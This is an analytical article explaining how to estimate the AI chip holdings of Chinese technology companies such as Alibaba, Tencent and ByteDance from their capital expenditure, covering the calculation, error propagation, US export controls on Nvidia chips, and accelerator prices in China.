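# Estimating Chinese technology companies' AI chip holdings from their capital expenditure

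## How a spending figure becomes a chip count

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are among China's biggest buyers of AI computing hardware, but none of them publishes how many AI accelerators it owns. An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Huawei's Ascend chips are the best known in China. Analysts estimate how many accelerators a company owns from its capital expenditure (capex), the amount it reports spending in a period on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and land. They work out how much of that money bought accelerators and divide by the cost of one.

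The large US cloud companies also report their capex regularly without breaking out the part that goes to AI or to chips, as Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the world's stock of AI computing power, points out. But Nvidia states roughly what share of its data-centre revenue comes from its largest cloud customers, and Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated each customer's portion. For China, Epoch AI relies mainly on Nvidia's revenue from the less powerful chips it made for that market, which gives one total for all Chinese buyers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and leaves the split between individual companies to future work.

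Sales records do not supply that split either. Nvidia reports revenue by billing address, which does not show where a chip runs or who owns it. According to Fortune (2025), customers billed in Singapore accounted for $10.1 billion in one quarter of 2025, and customers billed in China accounted for $2.8 billion. Nvidia said that the products billed to Singapore were "almost always shipped elsewhere".

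People want chip counts for two reasons. The first is to judge US export controls, which since 2022 have restricted the chips that China may buy. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to count the whole country's supply, argues that without a credible figure, any judgment of the controls rests on hunches. A national total would mostly be enough for that purpose. The second reason is to compare companies, such as whether ByteDance has more computing power than Alibaba and how far either trails Meta. That requires a figure for each company, and capex is often the only number to start from.

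### What the count refers to

A company's holdings are the accelerators it owns at a given date, while its purchases are those it acquires over a period, such as a quarter or a year. Capex covers a period, so dividing it by a price gives purchases. If a headline figure for "the chips Tencent has" is based on one year's capex, it omits the chips Tencent bought in earlier years.

Rented chips are paid for through the owner's capex, and the tenant usually records the rent as a running cost. Epoch AI therefore credits them to the cloud company that owns them, and not to tenants such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which own very little of the computing power they use. Even a correct estimate of a company's holdings can fall well short of the computing power it is able to use. ChinaTalk's central estimate attributes more than a third of the computing power available to Chinese users to data centres abroad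 that they reach remotely. A US rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires licences for data centres that sell Chinese users significant amounts of computing power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Chips also differ in computing power, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100. They divide a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiply by the number of chips. If a chip does not support 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses its 16-bit speed. ChinaTalk's totals, which follow the same method, imply about 0.15 H100e for each Nvidia H20, 0.32 for each older A100 and 0.77 for each Huawei Ascend 910C. At that rate, 100,000 H20s equal about 15,000 H100e. The H800 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so 100,000 H800s equal 100,000 H100e.

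The H100e unit works tolerably for training but badly for inference, which means running a finished model for users. A language model has to fetch its parameters from memory repeatedly as it writes an answer, and the speed of that fetching (memory bandwidth) often limits it more than arithmetic does. Nvidia's H20 has weak arithmetic but high memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for serving users, though it counts as less than a sixth of an H100 in H100e. The unit therefore greatly understates the practical capacity of a company with a large stock of H20s. It may overstate the capacity of Huawei's chips, since the conversion uses rated speed and Epoch AI warns that rated speed may not match real performance. An estimate is most useful when it gives the number and type of chips first and the H100e afterwards.

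### The formula

For one company and one period:

**chips bought = capex × chip share × China share ÷ all-in price**

- **Capex** is the only factor the company itself may publish. It covers the whole group, including things unrelated to AI. Epoch AI notes that a large minority of Amazon's capex goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure, and Alibaba is a retailer too. The date matters as well, because a company can pay for a server in one quarter and receive it in another.
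- **The chip share** is the fraction of capex that pays for accelerators, here together with the servers and networking around them. Companies do not report it. Analysts borrow it from companies about which more is known, or from brokers' estimates.
- **The China share** is the fraction of that equipment money spent in mainland China. Chinese companies also build abroad, where they may buy other chips at other prices. To estimate worldwide holdings, an analyst runs the calculation once for each place and adds the results.
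- **The all-in price** is the cost of one accelerator plus its portion of the server, memory, ordinary processors and networking. If capex is in yuan and the price is in dollars, an exchange rate comes in here too.

The numbers in this example are invented. A company reports capex of 100 billion yuan and spends half of it on AI servers and networking. Of that half, 80%, or 40 billion yuan, goes to data centres in China. At an all-in price of 200,000 yuan per accelerator, 40 billion yuan buys 200,000 accelerators.

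The most common error in this calculation is mixing figures for complete equipment with figures for bare chips. Suppose the bare chip accounts for 120,000 of the 200,000 yuan. An analyst can use complete equipment for both the share of spending and the price, as above, or bare chips for both. With bare chips, the share falls from 50% to 30%, because the chip is 60% of the equipment cost, and 24 billion yuan divided by 120,000 again gives 200,000 accelerators. If the analyst instead divides the 24 billion by the all-in price of 200,000 yuan, the server's cost is deducted twice and the answer drops to 120,000. If the analyst divides the 40 billion yuan spent on complete equipment by the price of the bare chip, the server's cost is never deducted and the answer rises to about 333,000. Published estimates often give a "share spent on AI" without defining it, so a reader cannot always tell whether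 it covers complete equipment or only chips.

A smaller error can arise when a company buys several kinds of chip. Suppose it spends half of its 40 billion yuan on chips that cost 100,000 yuan each and half on chips that cost 300,000. It gets 200,000 of the cheaper chips and about 67,000 of the more expensive ones, for a total of about 267,000. Dividing the whole sum by the simple average price of 200,000 yuan would give only 200,000 chips. Analysts can avoid this error by first splitting the spending by chip type, which they also need to do to convert to H100e.

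To get from purchases to holdings, add up the periods and take away what has gone:

**holdings = chips owned at the start + chips bought in each period since − chips retired or resold**

If the invented company began with 50,000 accelerators, bought 100,000 in the first year and 200,000 in the second, and retired or sold 20,000, it holds 330,000. Analysts most often leave out the retirements and sales, because they lack data. ChinaTalk's national count, for instance, does not subtract chips that have burnt out. The omission matters little while purchases are growing fast, because most of the chips are new, but it matters more each year after that growth slows. Companies also own chips before they can use them, since installing a cluster after delivery can take weeks or months, according to Epoch AI.

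### How errors multiply

Capex is the only one of the four inputs that may come from published accounts, and because ByteDance is privately held, even its capex figure comes from the press. Suppose capex is known, which is the easier case, and the chip share, the China share and the price are each uncertain by a factor of 1.5. That means the analyst is, say, 90% confident that each true value lies between the estimate divided by 1.5 and the estimate multiplied by 1.5.

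In the worst case, all three errors go in the same direction and the result is off by a factor of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4. Independent errors seldom line up this way. On a logarithmic scale, multiplication becomes addition, and the squares of the independent errors' spreads add. Three equal spreads therefore combine into one that is √3, or about 1.73, times as wide. Converted back to the ordinary scale, the uncertainty is a factor of 1.5 to the power 1.73, or about 2.02, assuming that being too high or too low by the same factor is equally likely. The invented company's 200,000 accelerators become a range of roughly 100,000 to 400,000.

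Better information about one factor reduces the uncertainty only a little. Knowing the exact price would lower it from 2.0 to 1.8, and knowing the exact China share as well would lower it to 1.5.

The square-root rule fails when the errors are correlated, as they often are in this work. An analyst who is too bullish about a company's AI plans in China may set both the chip share and the China share too high, and those errors compound. If an underestimate of the price always accompanies them, the uncertainty rises to a factor of 3.4. Other correlations are harmless because the calculation divides by the price. An analyst who overestimates what servers cost will overstate both the chip share and the all-in price, and the two errors largely cancel. If they cancel completely, only the uncertainty in the China share remains, a factor of 1.5.

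Errors that repeat from year to year add the most uncertainty to an estimate of holdings. If a company bought the same amount in each of four years, and each year's estimate were uncertain by a factor of 2 for unrelated reasons, the total would be uncertain by a factor of only about 1.4, since some years would come out too high and others too low. In practice, the analyst tends to use the same chip share and the same assumptions about prices every year, so the errors repeat and the total is about as uncertain as any single year.

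Shared errors can also cancel out in comparisons between companies. If the estimates for Alibaba and Tencent use the same wrong price, both counts will be wrong, but the ratio between them won't be affected. Epoch AI similarly warns that two owners' ranges may overlap even when the smaller owner is unlikely to have more chips, because part of each range reflects shared uncertainty about the total number of chips. A ranking of the three Chinese companies may therefore be more reliable than any of the three counts, provided the analyst used the same method and assumptions for all three.

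Epoch AI and ChinaTalk both handle uncertainty with Monte Carlo simulation. A program draws a value for each input from a range the analyst has chosen, computes the answer, repeats this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case), and reports the median and a range that contains 90% of the results. The method can handle lopsided ranges, and linked inputs if the analyst specifies the links, but it cannot account for facts nobody has thought of. ChinaTalk's simulation of chips smuggled into China in 2025 initially gave a median of 240,000 H100e. After news broke of an alleged $2.6 billion smuggling scheme by executives of the server maker Supermicro, ChinaTalk raised the lower bound, and the median rose to 312,000.

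### Which Nvidia chips China could buy, and when

The price and the H100e conversion both depend on which chip the company bought, and US law largely determined which Nvidia chips it could buy each year. The dates below come from Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) and ChinaTalk, and the H100e values are calculated from ChinaTalk's totals.

| Nvidia chip | Legal for sale to China | H100e per chip | What ended or limited sales |
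|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to autumn 2022 | 0.32 | US licence requirement for the A100 and H100, August 2022; broader rules that October |
| A800 and H800 | Late 2022 to October 2023 | 0.32 and 1.0 | Lower performance thresholds |
| H20 | After October 2023, to April 2025 | 0.15 | Licence requirement for the H20 |
| H20, under licence | From August 2025 | 0.15 | Sales of only about $60 million by early 2026 |
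| H200, under licence | From February 2026 | About 1.0 | Chinese import limits; Nvidia's halt in November 2026 |

The 2022 export controls covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800 by slowing the links and leaving the arithmetic almost unchanged. The 2023 rules limited arithmetic much more strictly, so Nvidia designed the H20, which has much slower arithmetic. The same spending therefore bought very different amounts of H100e in 2023 and 2024, and an analyst who assumes the same chip for both years will get at least one of them badly wrong.

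The April 2025 stop in Nvidia's legal sales to China was less complete than it looks in the table. Washington reversed it about three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*) and granted licences in August. Yet Nvidia earned only some $60 million under them, compared with the $4.5 billion charge it had taken for H20 stock and purchase commitments. A capex estimate can treat legal Nvidia supply to China as more or less ending in April 2025 and not resuming until well into 2026. Nvidia said the Chinese government was meanwhile encouraging companies to buy from domestic suppliers, and Epoch AI found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power in China.

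The H200 is a full-strength chip from Nvidia's previous generation. President Trump announced in December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy it, and a January 2026 rule allowed case-by-case licences, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The licence Nvidia received in February covered small amounts and required the chips to pass through the United States for inspection, where they incur a 25% tariff. In mid-July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries under Chinese import licences, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. James puts each company's US allowance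 at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion of them there in the quarter to 25 October. She gave no reason. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) adds that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that around 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Most of the Hong Kong stock cannot have been part of that quarter's sales, because $2.4 billion spread over 600,000 chips is $4,000 each, far below any plausible price for an H200. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), published on 1 December after Nvidia had reinstated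 Huang as chief executive, still describes the halt and mentions no restart.

For estimates of 2026 purchases, the figure to use for the mainland is small, about 10,000 H200s per company. The chips in Hong Kong are harder to account for. If Chinese companies have already paid for some of them, the money may appear in this year's capex while the chips sit in a warehouse, and the formula would count them as if they were running.

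## The share of spending that buys chips: Microsoft, Meta and a Chinese estimate

To estimate the share of capex that buys chips, it is best to start with companies whose chip purchases analysts can estimate without using capex. Microsoft and Meta come closest, because both depend mainly on Nvidia for AI chips. Multiplying Nvidia's revenue by each company's estimated share of it gives the amount that company spends with Nvidia, which can then be divided by the company's capex.

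### Working back from Nvidia's revenue

Epoch AI starts with two analysts' estimates to work out how much of Nvidia's total revenue comes from Microsoft and Meta. Bloomberg's figures, which run to January 2025, put Microsoft at 19% and Meta at 9.3%. Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100, H200 and H20) and Meta bought 224,000, which Epoch AI converts to 18% and 8.4% of revenue. Epoch AI settles on 19% and 9.5%. Data-centre products made up about 88% of Nvidia's revenue in 2024, and the two companies buy little of the rest, which includes gaming cards. Dividing by 0.88 therefore gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue and Meta about 11%.

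Nvidia's accounts offer some support for the Microsoft figure. Its annual report for fiscal 2024 (roughly calendar 2023) attributed about 19% of total revenue to one unnamed customer that bought mostly through intermediaries. *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* names Microsoft as the main candidate.

Epoch AI then multiplies each share by Nvidia's data-centre revenue and divides the product by the company's reported capex. For both companies, the result rises quickly through 2023 and reaches about 30% in 2024.

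The analysts' estimates stop at the beginning of 2025, so the method needs an assumption for that year. If Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's share of Meta's capex would have fallen. Epoch AI thinks it rose instead, since Meta's capex was growing fast, presumably because of AI. Assuming that Meta accounted for 13% to 14% of Nvidia's revenue gives a slight rise, and Epoch AI uses about 13%. This reasoning is reasonable but not conclusive, because a company that starts building much larger data centres pays for land and construction before it pays for servers, so Nvidia's share of its capex could fall for a while even in an AI boom.

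Epoch AI also worked in the other direction, estimating Nvidia purchases from capex. By this method, Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue and Microsoft for about 18%, compared with 13% and 21% by the first method. Epoch AI calls its capex figures "quite plausibly consistent" with the analysts' estimates and leaves a full model for later.

Comparing the two results as shares of capex requires Nvidia's revenue in dollars. Epoch AI equates $10 billion with about 5% of Nvidia's 2025 data-centre revenue, which implies a total of about $200 billion. The first method then has Microsoft spending 38% of its capex on Nvidia products and Meta 36%, while the direct model gives 33% and 31%. The two estimates for each company differ by a factor of less than 1.2, which is good agreement by the standards of this work. The agreement on Meta is weaker evidence than it looks, because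 Epoch AI had already used capex to raise its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue from 11% to 13%, and the direct model gives 11%.

These percentages also fall between the two definitions of chip share. Nvidia's data-centre revenue includes chips and Nvidia's networking gear, but not the parts and labour that server makers add. It also excludes chips from AMD, Nvidia's main US rival. AMD's largest AI customers are Meta and Microsoft, but its sales are far smaller than Nvidia's. Two prices that Epoch AI cites allow a rough conversion to the cost of complete equipment. Google ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each, while complete GB200 racks with networking typically cost less than $50,000 per chip. If Nvidia's part is about three-quarters of the cost of complete equipment, Microsoft and Meta spent between roughly 40% and 50% of their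 2025 capex on AI equipment.

### The discount for large buyers

A company's share of Nvidia's revenue equals its share of Nvidia's chips only if all buyers pay the same price. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, reports that the largest cloud companies pay 5% to 10% less for servers than smaller specialist clouds. Epoch AI corrects for this discount as follows.

Let p be the full price, d the large buyers' discount and h the fraction of all chips that large buyers take. Large buyers pay p(1 − d) and everyone else pays p, so the average price is:

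**h·p(1 − d) + (1 − h)·p = p(1 − h·d)**

A dollar buys 1 ÷ p(1 − d) chips at the discounted price and 1 ÷ p(1 − h·d) chips at the average price. Dividing the first by the second gives the number of chips a large buyer gets for each chip that the average price would suggest:

**(1 − h·d) ÷ (1 − d)**

With h at 50% and d at 5%, the factor is 0.975 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.03. With d at 10%, it is 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. Microsoft's 21% share of revenue therefore corresponds to about 22% of the chips. The factor is well below 1/(1 − d) because large buyers make up half the market, so their discount also lowers the average price.

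The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the revenue shares. It is needed only when an analyst starts from an average price, because an analyst who knows what a particular company paid can divide by that price instead.

### Why the share differs between companies

The same arithmetic gives very different results for the five largest US buyers. The capex figures and revenue shares below are Epoch AI's estimates for 2025, and the last two columns assume Nvidia data-centre revenue of $200 billion.

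| Company | Capex, $ billion | Share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue | Spending on Nvidia, $ billion | Nvidia's share of capex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 35 (year to November) | 7–8% | 14–16 | 40–46% |
| Microsoft | About 110 | 21% | 42 | 38% |
| Meta | 72 | 13% | 26 | 36% |
| Google | About 90 | 9% | 18 | 20% |
| Amazon | More than 110 | 9% | 18 | Less than 16% |

Oracle's share is the highest because it leases its data centres. It told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex goes to equipment, while leases cover land, buildings and power, and that it pays nothing on a lease until the finished data centre is handed over. Epoch AI raised its estimate for Oracle because of this. An estimate based on capex alone would have Oracle accounting for 6% of Nvidia's revenue and spending 34% of its capex on Nvidia products. The size of the adjustment is a judgment, and it may be too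 small given how much of Oracle's capex goes to equipment, though some of that equipment serves ordinary cloud customers.

Google's figure is low because it counts only Nvidia chips. Google also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and spent about $12 billion to $13 billion on them in 2025. Including them raises its chip spending to about 34% of capex, close to Microsoft's and Meta's shares. Counting only Nvidia chips would also miss a large part of what any Chinese company that designs its own chips owns.

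Amazon also spends on its own chips and on warehouses. An analyst who applied Meta's 36% to Amazon's capex would estimate that it bought at least $40 billion of Nvidia products, more than twice Epoch AI's estimate.

An average across companies is not much help either. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together had $416 billion of capital expenditure in 2025, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, including equipment acquired through finance leases (in effect, purchases on credit). Their combined Nvidia spending in the table is $104 billion, or 25% of that, but none of the four companies has a share near 25%.

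### What Microsoft's accounts show

Microsoft's filings divide its physical assets into categories, which allows a separate check. Epoch AI found that these assets, valued at purchase price, grew by $68 billion in the second half of 2025, nearly as much as in the whole previous year. Servers, networking and other IT equipment made up 57% of the growth, and buildings made up 39%.

The 57% probably understates how much of Microsoft's new spending goes to equipment. It is based on net growth in assets, which subtracts what Microsoft retired, and most of what it retires is old servers. Epoch AI's figures imply retirements of about $13 billion. If all of that was IT equipment, then equipment made up about $52 billion of Microsoft's $81 billion in new assets, or 64%. Microsoft's later disclosures are consistent with the higher figure. In the quarter to June 2026, about two-thirds of its $41 billion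 capex went to short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, according to BTW Media.

The 64% figure is an upper limit on the chip share because it includes ordinary servers and storage for customers who don't use AI. The estimate from Nvidia's revenue, between 40% and 50% for complete AI equipment, is well below that limit.

According to the same accounts, assets that Microsoft had received but not yet paid for rose by about $16 billion in those six months. Microsoft counts equipment as capex when it pays, so its capex for the period left out a good deal of hardware it had already received.

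Breakdowns of a data centre's annual cost are a poor guide to the share of capital spending that buys chips. In a model of a one-gigawatt US data centre, Epoch AI spreads each purchase over its useful life, with an allowance for the cost of capital. A dollar spent on servers adds 24 cents to the annual cost, while a dollar spent on the building adds 13 cents, because servers wear out sooner. If servers made up 60% of the combined spending on servers and the building, they would make up about 73% of the combined annual cost. Using 73% as the chip share would inflate the chip count by more than a fifth.

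### Caijing's estimate for China

In November 2024, the business magazine Caijing applied similar reasoning to China in an article by Wu Junyu, which ChinaTalk's *China’s Weird Chip Surplus, Explained* summarises in English. Caijing argued that capex is a good proxy for investment in computing centres because companies usually spend it on chips and on leasing land. It reported that capex at Alibaba, Tencent and the search company Baidu totalled 50.44 billion yuan in the first half of 2024, up 121.6% on a year earlier, and projected more than 130 billion yuan for the full year.

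Other forecasts were lower. A September 2024 broker's report, *国产算力B端篇* (缪, 2024), forecast about 109 billion yuan, and the brokerage Zheshang Securities forecast about 100 billion, according to Silicon UK's *ByteDance Capex Dwarfs Chinese Rivals In AI Spending Boom*. Caijing's forecast was closer. Tencent alone reported more than 76.7 billion yuan for the year (Yicai Global, *Computer industry*, 2025). Alibaba and Baidu had spent about 27 billion between them by June, and spending the same again in the second half would have taken the three companies' total past 130 billion.

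The weaker part of Caijing's argument is that it treats capex and AI investment as nearly the same. Global Times went further and described the first-half figures, 23 billion yuan each for Alibaba and Tencent and 4.2 billion for Baidu, as the companies' investment in AI. Those amounts add up to almost the same total as Caijing's figure for their entire capex. Taken literally, this implies a chip share close to 100%, with almost nothing left for warehouses, offices or ordinary servers.

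Caijing's count of one million chips covers the whole country, so the chips can't all be credited to Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu. Its spending total includes the three companies' 130 billion yuan, 84.5 billion that two state-owned telecom operators planned to invest in computing, and at least 27.5 billion from local governments and state firms. Caijing concluded that China had added 700,000 Nvidia H20s and 300,000 Huawei chips in 2024. Many of the Huawei chips went to the telecom operators. China Mobile alone invited bids for more than 9,200 Ascend servers, which would hold about 36,000 to 74,000 chips at four to eight per server.

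ChinaTalk's summary gives no chip share or price for this estimate, but readers can roughly work out the share it implies. An H20 cost $12,000 to $13,000, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Tech Giants Pouring Cash Into AI Processors*. If a Huawei chip cost the same, a million chips would cost 89 billion yuan, at about 7.1 yuan to the dollar. Caijing's total of 242 billion yuan for the three groups' spending leaves out ByteDance, which surely bought some of the chips. Zheshang expected ByteDance's capex to double to 160 billion yuan in 2025, which implies about 80 billion in 2024 and raises the total to 322 billion.

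SemiAnalysis had a higher count for the same year, but Caijing reported that most people in the Chinese industry did not find it credible. The table compares what the two counts imply. Its last row assumes bare chips make up 60% to 75% of the cost of complete equipment.

| | Caijing | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20s added in 2024 | 700,000 | More than 1 million |
| Huawei and other Chinese chips | 300,000 | 550,000 |
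| Cost of the bare chips, billion yuan | 89 | 137 |
| Bare chips as a share of 322 billion yuan | 28% | 43% |
| Complete equipment as a share | 37–46% | 57–71% |

Both results are possible, so disagreement over how many chips China bought in 2024 implies disagreement over the share of spending that went to chips. The true shares are probably somewhat lower than those in the table, because the 322 billion yuan still omits spending by Huawei, the operator China Unicom and many smaller buyers.

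### Whether a US share fits China

The US figure of 40% to 50% for complete AI equipment can't simply carry over, because Chinese companies build differently and buy different chips.

Leasing data centres raises the share of Chinese companies' capital expenditure that buys chips. ByteDance rents many of its data centres, which makes it more like Oracle than Microsoft. Cheaper construction also raises this share. Microsoft's capital expenditure is 64% equipment and 36% everything else. If a Chinese company bought the same things but paid half as much for everything except equipment, equipment would be 64/82, or 78%, of its capital expenditure.

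The H20's lower price, however, reduces the share of spending that goes to accelerators, because a server full of H20s still needs memory, ordinary processors, a rack and a building. Epoch AI uses a price of $30,000 to $40,000 or more for the GPUs that US cloud companies were installing in 2025, about three times the price of an H20.

Restricted supply can raise or lower the chip share. In August 2023, a planner at a leading Chinese technology company said the company had paid 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices for A100s, H100s and their China-specific versions, according to ChinaTalk. Such prices raise the share without adding any chips, but the formula still works if the analyst divides by the price the company paid. When chips are unavailable at any price, as legal Nvidia chips mostly were after April 2025, a company may keep building while its equipment orders wait, which lowers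 the share. It may also pay early to secure a place in the queue. In the second quarter of 2026, Tencent paid out about 59.3 billion yuan in capex, of which about 51.4 billion, or 87%, was prepayments for computing power equipment that had yet to arrive, according to NextFin News' *China's Tech Giants Pour Billions in AI Infrastructure in Q2*.

The little Chinese evidence available is a better guide than an adjusted US number. Zheshang forecast that ByteDance would spend 90 billion yuan of its 160 billion yuan capital expenditure for 2025, or 56%, on computing power, and the rest on data centres and other infrastructure. "Computing power" may include some ordinary servers.

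Goldman Sachs' *China's AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) gives a wider and generally higher range. It reports that Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50% to 75% of their capex on foreign chips and are now shifting towards domestic ones. The upper figure makes more sense for complete servers than for bare chips. If bare chips took 75% of capex and made up at most three-quarters of equipment costs, equipment would use up the entire budget and leave nothing for buildings.

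A calculation for Tencent gives a lower share. Wallstreetcn's *"Big Card Buyer" Microsoft* (2024), citing the Financial Times, reports Omdia's estimate that Tencent and ByteDance each bought 230,000 Hopper chips in 2024. If Tencent's were all H20s at about $12,500 each, they cost about 20 billion yuan, or 27% of its 76.7 billion yuan capex. Counting complete equipment rather than chips alone would raise the share to between 35% and 44%.

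This estimate may be too low. Omdia's count excludes Huawei's chips, and Epoch AI notes that Omdia's total for Nvidia's 2024 sales is well below its own, perhaps because Omdia's covers only part of the year. Tencent also spent 36.58 billion yuan, nearly half of its annual capex, in the final quarter, and some of the chips it bought then may not have arrived until 2025.

### A range for the Chinese companies

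The evidence supports a range of 40% to 75%, with 55% as the central value. All three figures cover complete AI equipment, so they should be used with an all-in price.

| Case | Chip share | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | Tencent's 2024 purchases by Omdia's count, and Caijing's national count, both imply about this much |
| Central | 55% | Zheshang's split for ByteDance is 56%, and the US figure of 40–50% needs raising for leased and cheaper buildings |
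| High | 75% | The top of Goldman Sachs' range, and about what Microsoft's equipment share would be with buildings at half the cost |

For a company with capex of 100 billion yuan, the equipment budget is 40 billion in the low case, 55 billion in the central case and 75 billion in the high case. The low and high cases each differ from the central one by a factor of about 1.4. The range is a judgment based on a handful of estimates, several of them from brokers who don't define their terms, and the central value depends heavily on one forecast for one company. I left Tencent's 87% outside the range because prepayments are a poor measure of how many chips a company received in the same period.

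A company's place in the range depends on what else it buys. A company that rents its buildings and does little besides internet services should be in the upper half, while one that also pays for warehouses, or builds its own data centres well before it can fill them, should be in the lower half. The share can also change from year to year. A company rushing to buy H20s before a ban would have spent a higher share on chips that year than in the next, when it had the buildings but could no longer buy the chips.

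## What an accelerator costs in China

An analyst can convert an equipment budget into a chip count by dividing it by the price per accelerator, but press reports quote three kinds of price for the same accelerator. The lowest is for the bare chip, which suppliers usually sell as a card with its own memory. The next is the price of a complete server divided by the number of accelerators inside, usually eight. The highest is the price per accelerator of an installed cluster, which also includes the switches and cables between servers.

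### Chip, server and cluster

In early 2024, Chinese distributors advertised Nvidia's H20 at about 110,000 yuan per card and 1.4 million yuan for an eight-chip server, or 175,000 yuan per chip, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Readying H20 AI GPU for Chinese Market*. The server therefore added about 65,000 yuan, or 59%, to the price of each card.

For the H100, Epoch AI cites an estimate that the server added only 38% to the price of the chip. In dollars, though, the server adds almost the same amount in both cases, a little over $9,000 per chip. The ordinary processors, memory and casing cost about the same whichever accelerators the server holds, so they add a larger percentage to the price of a cheaper chip.

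Networking between servers is harder to price. It makes up 15% to 20% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and computing hardware makes up nearly all the rest, so networking adds roughly a fifth to what customers spend on chips. For the H20, that is a fifth of the card price, or 22,000 yuan, which brings the cluster price to about 197,000 yuan per chip. The networking figure is only a rough guide, because the network a company needs depends on how many chips it connects, not on their price.

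Suppose a company spends 10 billion yuan on complete H20 clusters. At the cluster price, it gets about 51,000 chips. An analyst who divided the spending by the server price would count 57,000, and one who divided it by the card price would count 91,000, almost 80% too many.

Prices calculated from headlines can also be too high. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, which comes to $100,000 each. That is more than twice the usual cost per chip of GB200 racks with networking, and Epoch AI suspects that the $40 billion also covered more chips or equipment other than computers.

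Large companies pay less than distributors' advertised prices. Epoch AI's central estimate for an H20 card in 2024 is $12,200, or about 88,000 yuan. Adding 65,000 yuan for the server and 18,000 for networking brings the total to about 170,000 yuan. The chip is only half of that, whereas the conversions for China in the previous section assumed 60% to 75%, based on US equipment. At 170,000 yuan each, the 230,000 chips that Omdia attributes to Tencent in 2024 would have cost about 39 billion yuan installed, or 51% of Tencent's capex, compared with 35% to 44% in the earlier calculation. A chip share as low as 40% therefore looks less likely, unless Tencent also paid much less for servers than distributors charged.

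### Nvidia and AMD chips for the Chinese market

The H20's price fell slightly between 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI uses a range of $10,000 to $15,000 for 2024 and $10,000 to $13,000 for 2025, with a central value of $11,400 in 2025. The 2024 range is supported by analysts' estimates that Nvidia shipped about a million H20s that year for more than $12 billion, or a little over $12,000 each.

The H800, which Nvidia sold in China until October 2023, cost far more than the older A800. Reuters reported a price of 2 million yuan for an eight-chip H800 server, or 250,000 yuan per chip. The A800 cost about $10,000 as a bare chip. A company's average price for 2023 depends heavily on how many of each it bought.

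In January 2026 the H200 cost about $27,000 in China, or 189,000 yuan at 7 yuan to the dollar, according to The Standard's *Nvidia requires full upfront payment for H200 chips in China, sources say*. This was the price for orders, months before the first small deliveries. The 25% US tariff may add to it, depending on whether Nvidia or the customer pays the tariff.

Zuhair's earlier article, *NVIDIA Plans to Make the H200 AI Chip an Appealing Option*, reported that the H200 would cost only slightly more than the H20. The later price of $27,000 for an H200 card fits that report only if it is compared with the price of an H20 bought as part of a server. It is 8% more than that price, which was 175,000 yuan, but more than twice the price of an H20 card.

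AMD's MI308X is a reduced version of its MI300X for China. Epoch AI puts the MI300X at $10,000 to $15,000 and notes that Microsoft pays around $10,000, so $12,000 is a reasonable working price for the MI308X. An error in this price would barely affect the estimate, since AMD sold few MI308Xs in China.

### Chinese chips

TechPowerUp reported that distributors charged 120,000 yuan for Huawei's Ascend 910B in early 2024, slightly more than for an H20. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* puts the 910B's price at about a third of the H100's, which is about 67,000 yuan at a typical 2024 H100 price of $28,000. Distributors' mark-ups probably explain part of the difference, and a company that bought directly from Huawei may have paid closer to the lower figure.

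Evidence on Huawei's newer chips is better and more recent. At the start of 2026, the Ascend 910C cost about 90,000 yuan and its successor, the 950PR, about 60,000. By September their prices had risen to more than 110,000 and 80,000 yuan, according to Reuters. In March, BNN Bloomberg (2026) put the 950PR at about 50,000 yuan with conventional memory and 70,000 with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the faster, stacked memory that most AI chips use. Bulk orders from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent then pushed the price up 20% within weeks, The Information reported.

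Huawei's most expensive card is the 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026. In September Huawei was quoting customers more than 250,000 yuan for it, 20% to 50% above the price two months earlier. The 950DT is mainly for training models and generating answers, while the 950PR uses different memory and handles the first stage of a request, processing the user's input. An analyst who knows only that a company bought "Ascend 950s" could be wrong about the price by a factor of three.

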